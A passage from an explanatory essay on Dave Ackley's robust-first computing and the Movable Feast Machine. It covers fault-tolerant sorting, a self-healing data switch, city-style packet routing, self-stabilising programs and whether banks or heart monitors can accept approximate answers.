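| 2 | 0.8 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

In every case the decentralized version made fewer errors than the traditional algorithm. Bubble sort still works with one movable frozen cell because every out-of-order pair includes a working cell that can start the swap.

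A frozen cell is much worse for bubble sort than it looks from the table. Cells can swap only with their neighbours, so none can get past it. The numbers on each side end up sorted among themselves, which leaves at most two breaks in the order. But if the frozen cell is in the middle, about half the numbers are stuck on the wrong side. The total positional error would be around 2,500, compared with 3,333 for a random order. Selection sort can swap cells over long distances, so it can move numbers past the frozen cell.

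Short moves therefore limit the harm from a bad comparison but make a dead element harder to get past. The DHS partly avoids this problem because its channel has many rows, so atoms can go around a dead site. A line of dead sites across the whole channel would still stop the numbers from getting through.

The experiments also support using interchangeable workers, within limits. Lists still came out fully sorted when Zhang and colleagues mixed cells running different algorithms. But when one group sorted in ascending order and the other in descending order, the lists settled at between 38% and 74% sorted. The bit flips in the DHS test could not produce this kind of conflict, because the Sorters' directions are in their shared code. A programming error that reversed those directions would affect every Sorter.

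Zhang and colleagues also argue that their algorithms show "delayed gratification", meaning that the list sometimes becomes less sorted before it improves. For bubble sort, their measure of this rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.37 with three. They interpret the increase as a basic form of problem-solving. A simpler explanation for bubble sort is that the result depends on how one measures order. Swapping the middle two numbers of 3 4 1 2 gives 3 1 4 2. The number of places where a number is immediately followed by a smaller one rises from one to two, but the number of reversed pairs, which need not be neighbours, falls from four to three. Every swap of two neighbours that are out of order removes exactly one reversed pair, so by that measure bubble sort never makes the list less sorted.

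### What it costs in speed

Decentralizing a sorting algorithm doesn't always add much work. Zhang and colleagues' bubble sort made about as many swaps as the traditional version, which needed 1.5 times as many comparisons and swaps in total. But their selection sort made 11 times as many swaps as the traditional one.

The distance between compared items matters more. Olesker-Taylor (2025), in *A Randomised Approach to Distributed Sorting*, studied a sorter that compares randomly picked pairs, like the one Gavenčiak and colleagues used, but whose comparisons are never wrong. Sorting n items exactly takes about n² comparisons if the sorter picks only neighbours, and about n² log n if it picks any two positions with equal probability, because the last corrections must wait until it happens to pick particular pairs.

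Olesker-Taylor proved that a mixture of distances is much faster. If the chance of picking two positions is inversely proportional to the distance between them, the sorter needs only about n(log n)² comparisons. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, that is about 400 million comparisons instead of a trillion. The work also divides well among processors, and with n/4 of them, a version of the method finishes in about (log n)² rounds.

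This sorter is also robust. If each step works with probability at least p and otherwise does nothing, the time limits grow by a factor of 1/p. A sorter whose steps fail half the time therefore takes about twice as long but still returns an exact result. The proof does not cover steps that put a pair in the wrong order or damage the data, so it assumes much milder faults than the DHS experiment did.

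The MFM could not take full advantage of the faster method because its tiles communicate only with adjacent tiles. If the items were laid out in a line, an average comparison would span about n/(2 ln n) places, and the total distance messages travel would grow as n² log n, which is no better than swapping neighbours. Much of the DHS's slowness therefore comes from the local communication that indefinite scalability requires. A robust sorter on an ordinary network, with fast links between distant machines, could be faster.

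## What do the other demonstrations add, and do they answer the need for exact results?

In the Demon Horde Sort, the Sorters can be almost anywhere in the channel, so the DRegs only have to keep enough of them there. But many useful programs need particular parts in particular places, and Ackley's data switch shows how an MFM program can rebuild such an arrangement after damage.

### A switch that grows back

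The switch passes data packets between four ports. Ackley starts it as a single wall atom on a patch of four simulated tiles. The atom grows into a box with an outer layer of inert wall, which holds the ports. Inside, evenly spaced routing atoms scan for nearby ports and exchange the results. This creates a gradient towards each port that can guide packets even though no atom holds a map of the whole switch.

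After 1,000 AEPS the switch was complete but had a backlog of packets, and by 2,000 it was running smoothly. At 2,500 Ackley reset three of the four tiles. The switch began to regrow at once, and by 3,000 it had almost healed.

No supervisor directed the repair. Ackley says conventional programmers build things once and trust them to stay intact, while robust-first programs keep building themselves. If the rules for building a wall also apply whenever a piece of wall is missing, the program needs no separate procedure for detecting damage.

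The repair restored the switch but probably not its contents, since any packets on the three tiles would have disappeared in the reset unless a copy existed elsewhere. Each packet has an 8-bit sequence number, which could help a receiver notice a gap, but the numbers repeat after 256 packets and the switch does not put messages back together. As in the Demon Horde Sort's fault test, the damage also did not affect the code for each type of atom. Ackley calls the switch a "toy" and reports one run as a series of snapshots, without counting lost packets.

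### A city, a wire and a cell

In *Local Routing in a new Indefinitely Scalable Architecture*, Small measured packet delivery in a more elaborate MFM program that grows a city from one street atom. The street copies itself in a straight line and sometimes creates an intersection. Streets lay sidewalks, sidewalks create buildings, and buildings send out cars, which stand for packets of data. The MFM has no unique addresses, so a car's destination is one of 24 types of building, and any building of that type can receive it.

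Each sidewalk atom stores the distance in blocks to the nearest building of every type. With only two bits per type, it can record distances of up to three blocks. Intersections read these signs and direct the cars. In the most advanced version, an intersection also remembers where it last sent a car of each type, which keeps more cars out of dead ends. A car that runs out of fuel disappears. Small averaged the results over ten cities for each method:

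| Routing method | Cars that arrived | Events per successful trip |
|---|---|---|
| Random turns | 91% | 29.4 |
| Sidewalk signs | 98.2% | 20.05 |
| Signs and intersection memory | 98.22% | 17.7 |

Random turns work fairly well because the city is dense and buildings of the same type are never far apart. Small expects traffic to resume after many kinds of damage once the city has had a short time to rebuild, but did not measure this.

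Ackley and colleagues had already simulated two simpler parts in 2013. Their self-healing wire carries data, and their membrane rings separate the atoms inside from those outside. In the MFM that Small used, an event window covers 41 sites and extends four sites in a straight line from its centre. A window centred on one end of a broken wire could therefore include the other end across a gap of up to three sites. To close a wider gap, the wire would have to grow across it over several events.

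Moving an object larger than the event window is also difficult, because no single event can access all of it. *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley, 2018) addresses this with a cell called C211. Its interior atoms pass information to one another to coordinate the cell's movements, and a two-layer membrane adapts to what they do. The membrane atoms respond only to their surroundings and store no information that a fault could corrupt, though a fault could still change an atom's type. The cells can also split and fuse, and splitting could eventually let programs make spare copies of themselves. Ackley claims only "some" isolation for the membrane, so C211 is not yet a secure container for something like the Fork Bomb.

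### Have these programs run on hardware that really fails?

In a simulation, the experimenter decides what fails. Ackley now leads the T2 Tile Project, which builds physical tiles for the MFM. *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"* (Hurst, 2021) describes working prototypes, seven of them running together. Each is a flat box with connectors on four sides, and people can add or remove tiles while the others keep working.

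In *A pretty radical take on the future of programming*, a forum discussion that Ackley joined, one participant says the T2's grid has 60 by 40 sites, each updated about 20 times a second. At that speed, the data switch's 500 AEPS repair would take about 25 seconds. Ackley says that tiles connect only if they run the same underlying code, and that conventional cryptography protects updates to that code. The T2 therefore still relies on exact methods to protect the rules from which everything else regrows.

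Unplugging a tile is a real hardware failure, but an obvious one. Each tile is an ordinary computer whose processor normally gives exact results. There is little public evidence of progress since 2021. As of 2026, no published test appears to measure how the Demon Horde Sort, the data switch or any other MFM program copes with tiles that silently produce wrong results.

Other projects have come closer to such a test. Moreno and colleagues found that one machine in their cluster was causing extreme communication problems, so they ran their best-effort software on 256 processes with and without it. Typical speed, message delay and message loss were about the same either way, but the worst communication readings were up to orders of magnitude worse with the bad machine. The hardware anomaly was real, but the test measured the quality of communication, not the correctness of the answers.

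*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025) describes physical modules that communicate only with their neighbours. Together, hundreds of these modules can identify the shape they form, even when some modules fail or communication is faulty, and can locate missing or damaged parts. Local control can therefore work on imperfect hardware, but the bricks do not run the MFM.

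### Do bank accounts and heart monitors need exact answers?

A rough order may be good enough for a stream of random numbers, but a bank can't accept a roughly correct balance, and a patient may die if a heart monitor misses an emergency. Ackley does not exempt such uses, and his web page includes medical equipment among the computers that should put robustness first.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a machine with occasional small errors may be safer than one that is normally exact but sometimes fails completely. In a statement Wright published in *Great Innovative Idea* (2016), Ackley describes best-effort systems as "tending to do something sensible even if stressed beyond their normal limits".

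This reply works fairly well for the display on a heart monitor. A reading of 71 instead of 72 does no harm, and a new one soon replaces it, while a blank screen could be dangerous. The alarm is different because a single missed emergency could kill someone. Its designers would need strong evidence that it rarely fails.

The reply works badly for a bank, because an error in a balance carries into every later balance. The error may also be large. If a bank stores a balance in cents as a 32-bit number, flipping one bit can change it by as little as one cent or by more than $21 million, and half of the bits change it by more than $650.

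Refusing to answer can also do less harm than giving a wrong answer. Suppose one machine gives a wrong answer once in a million requests and another gives no answer once in 100,000. The first is better only if a wrong answer does less than ten times as much harm as a missing one. A bank can ask a customer to try again later, but it may not notice a wrong payment until the money is gone.

In the forum discussion, Ackley agrees with a participant who distinguishes two traditions in computing. One began with artillery control computers, which had to work despite continual disturbance. The other began with mainframes and led to most consumer devices. Ackley describes his project as bringing the principles of real-time control to programmable systems. A heart monitor is much closer to the first tradition than a bank ledger is.

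Another reply is that redundancy can make errors as rare as a task requires. For example, a longer channel improves the order that the Demon Horde Sort produces. In Small's city, about 1.8% of cars fail to arrive when intersections follow the signs. If a building sent three copies of each car and their losses were independent, all three would be lost about six times in a million.

But the losses are not independent, because with signs alone, an intersection that sends one car down a dead end also sends later cars of the same type there. Extra copies can also cause errors, such as a bank counting three copies of one deposit as three deposits. Redundancy suits tasks where repetition is harmless or the receiver can recognise duplicates.

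### Programs that return to the correct answer

Some programs do more than reduce the error rate. A self-stabilising program returns to a correct state from any state that a fault leaves it in, provided that its code survives and no further faults occur for long enough.

Suppose five sites in a row each store their distance from a port at the first site. The first site always resets its value to 0. Every other site sets its value to one more than the smallest value next to it. The correct values are 0 1 2 3 4. If a fault changes the last value to 0 and the sites then update together, they recover in three rounds:

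| Round | Stored distances |
|---|---|
| After the fault | 0 1 2 3 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 2 1 4 |
| 2 | 0 1 2 3 2 |
| 3 | 0 1 2 3 4 |

The error spreads briefly, but only the port can keep a value of 0, so the false distances disappear.

Small's sidewalk rule looks similar but lacks this property. A sidewalk atom changes its stored distance only when it finds a lower one, so the value can never rise. If a fault changed a 3 to a 0, the false value would spread along the block and direct cars towards a building that wasn't there. So a program that can regrow its parts after damage can still keep a wrong value indefinitely.

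Moreno and colleagues' graph-colouring test comes closer to self-stabilisation. Each point on a grid has one of three colours and may choose a new one if a neighbour has the same colour. A correct colouring therefore stays unchanged, while a corrupted point creates a conflict that its neighbours can detect. On 64 processes, the best-effort version ran 12.5 times as fast as the synchronised one, and its result had 73% less error. Some conflicts remained, but the program could count them, so a user would know how good the answer was.

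Neural cellular automata, in which every cell of a grid runs the same small neural network, can also recover a correct answer. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), researchers trained them to solve mazes and then damaged the paths they had found. The cells repaired the paths, even when the damage was on a larger scale than any in training. When each cell could control how often it updated, repairing and solving took about half as long, because the work went to the parts of the maze that still needed it. Robustness and efficiency improved together, contrary to the trade-off that Ackley generally expects. But these are test results, and they do not guarantee recovery from every possible fault.

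Self-stabilisation suits tasks where the program can recompute the answer from information that survived, such as finding a route or sorting an intact list. It cannot restore a bank balance from the balance alone. If a fault changes $120 to $150, both are valid balances, so the bank needs its transaction records or another copy to tell which is right. It also does little for a program that acts on an answer immediately, because a payment may go out before the program recovers.

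Ackley does not promise this kind of guarantee for the MFM. In the forum discussion, he says that conventional security proofs assume deterministic execution, so his group reasons statistically about what programs will do. In his 2016 statement, he mentions work on "quantified correctness", which would describe how robust a program is on average and in the worst case. An engineer could use this to estimate how often to expect a wrong balance, but the bank would still have to prevent or correct the error.

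### How a bank can survive a failed server

Conventional engineers can keep an exact balance by storing copies of it on several machines. Future of Coding's *Beyond Efficiency by Dave Ackley* (2024), the notes to a podcast about the essay, lists several established systems that give up some efficiency for robustness, including the distributed database FoundationDB.

Suppose a bank keeps an account on three servers, A, B and C, and confirms a deposit only after two of them have stored it. The account holds $100 and the customer deposits $20. A and B record $120 as version 2, while C is offline and still has $100 as version 1. If A then fails and C returns, the bank reads B and C and takes the newer version, $120. Any two servers include at least one that stored the latest confirmed deposit, so the bank still reads the correct balance after one failure. If two servers fail, the bank refuses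 requests until one comes back.

This design assumes that a server either returns what it stored or stops. Check digits can expose many corrupted records, which the bank then treats as missing. A server that sends different false answers to different machines is harder to handle, and the standard methods need at least four servers to tolerate one such server. Adding servers doesn't help if they all run the same faulty program.

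Replication takes extra storage, messages and waiting time, so it supports Ackley's view that robustness reduces efficiency. But it doesn't require the bank to accept approximate balances. Simpler systems have also been in commercial use for decades. *The Design and Architecture of the Microsoft Cluster Service* describes one in which a database or file server can restart on a second machine when the first fails.

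Engineers can also combine exact and best-effort methods. Moreno and colleagues distinguish a program's core computation from observations of it. An error in the core can grow through every later step, while a missing observation affects only the later analysis. They apply this distinction to simulations on a chip with 880,000 processors, where they sample the history of an evolving population in a way that tolerates hardware faults. A bank could similarly keep its ledger exact and use best-effort methods to estimate, live, how many payments it is handling.

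### Ackley's remarks on AI

Ackley presented his 2016 paper at an artificial intelligence conference, and it ends by discussing the field's old division between "neats", who prefer formal theories, and "scruffies", who experiment and use whatever works. He argues that deterministic hardware has given the neats a home-court advantage whose drawbacks are now too great, and suggests that they "try playing an away game". In the statement that Wright published that year, he also warns that the lack of robustness in computing becomes riskier as people give machines more responsibility, but he is talking about computers in general. He does not appear to have publicly connected the Demon Horde Sort or his other MFM programs to AI safety in 2025 or 2026.
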